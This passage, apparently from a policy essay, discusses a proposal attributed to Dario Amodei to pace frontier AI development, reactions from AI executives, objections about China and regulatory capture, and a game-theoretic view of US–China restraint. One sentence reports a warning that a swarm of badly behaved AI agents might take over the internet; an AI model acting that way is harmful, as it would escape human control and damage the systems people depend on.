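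Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed the idea two days earlier.

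One would expect the executives to agree quickly in an assurance game, where everyone is willing to slow down if the others do. But one would also expect it if they knew that agreeing committed them to nothing until a law passed.

Amodei wants China as a partner in the last of his steps. But he also promises that pacing will not make the United States lose its lead, rejects a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants to keep the export controls. In November he added an outline for a law that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

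Opponents cite China as the reason not to slow down at all. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. The objection has some force against the November plan. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a 90-day wait would use up nearly half of that lead, and a few such waits would use up all of it. American developers might regain part of the lead, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from, but how much is unknown. The 1 to 2 per cent estimate for safety rules does not apply here because it covers testing and paperwork, not deliberate delay.

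David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump, attacked the plan for a different reason. Axios reported in December that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would use the rules to protect itself from competitors. This objection would apply even if China had no AI industry. Critics who favour regulation share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition and asks why it should help to set the pace. Both objections are about who writes the rules, so Congress could meet them by giving the job to an independent regulator. It would still have to decide whether to slow down.

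Bauschard complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. A bigger problem for the pacing plan is that China might reject it. In the game, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each state because neither came out ahead. Under Amodei's plan, both countries would slow down with the United States ahead and China short of chips. That outcome is worth less than 4 to China and might be worth less than racing. If so, Chinese leaders would refuse even if no American had ever called AI a race. The United States could make the offer more attractive by easing the chip controls, but that would give up part of the lead that Amodei thinks makes slowing down safe.
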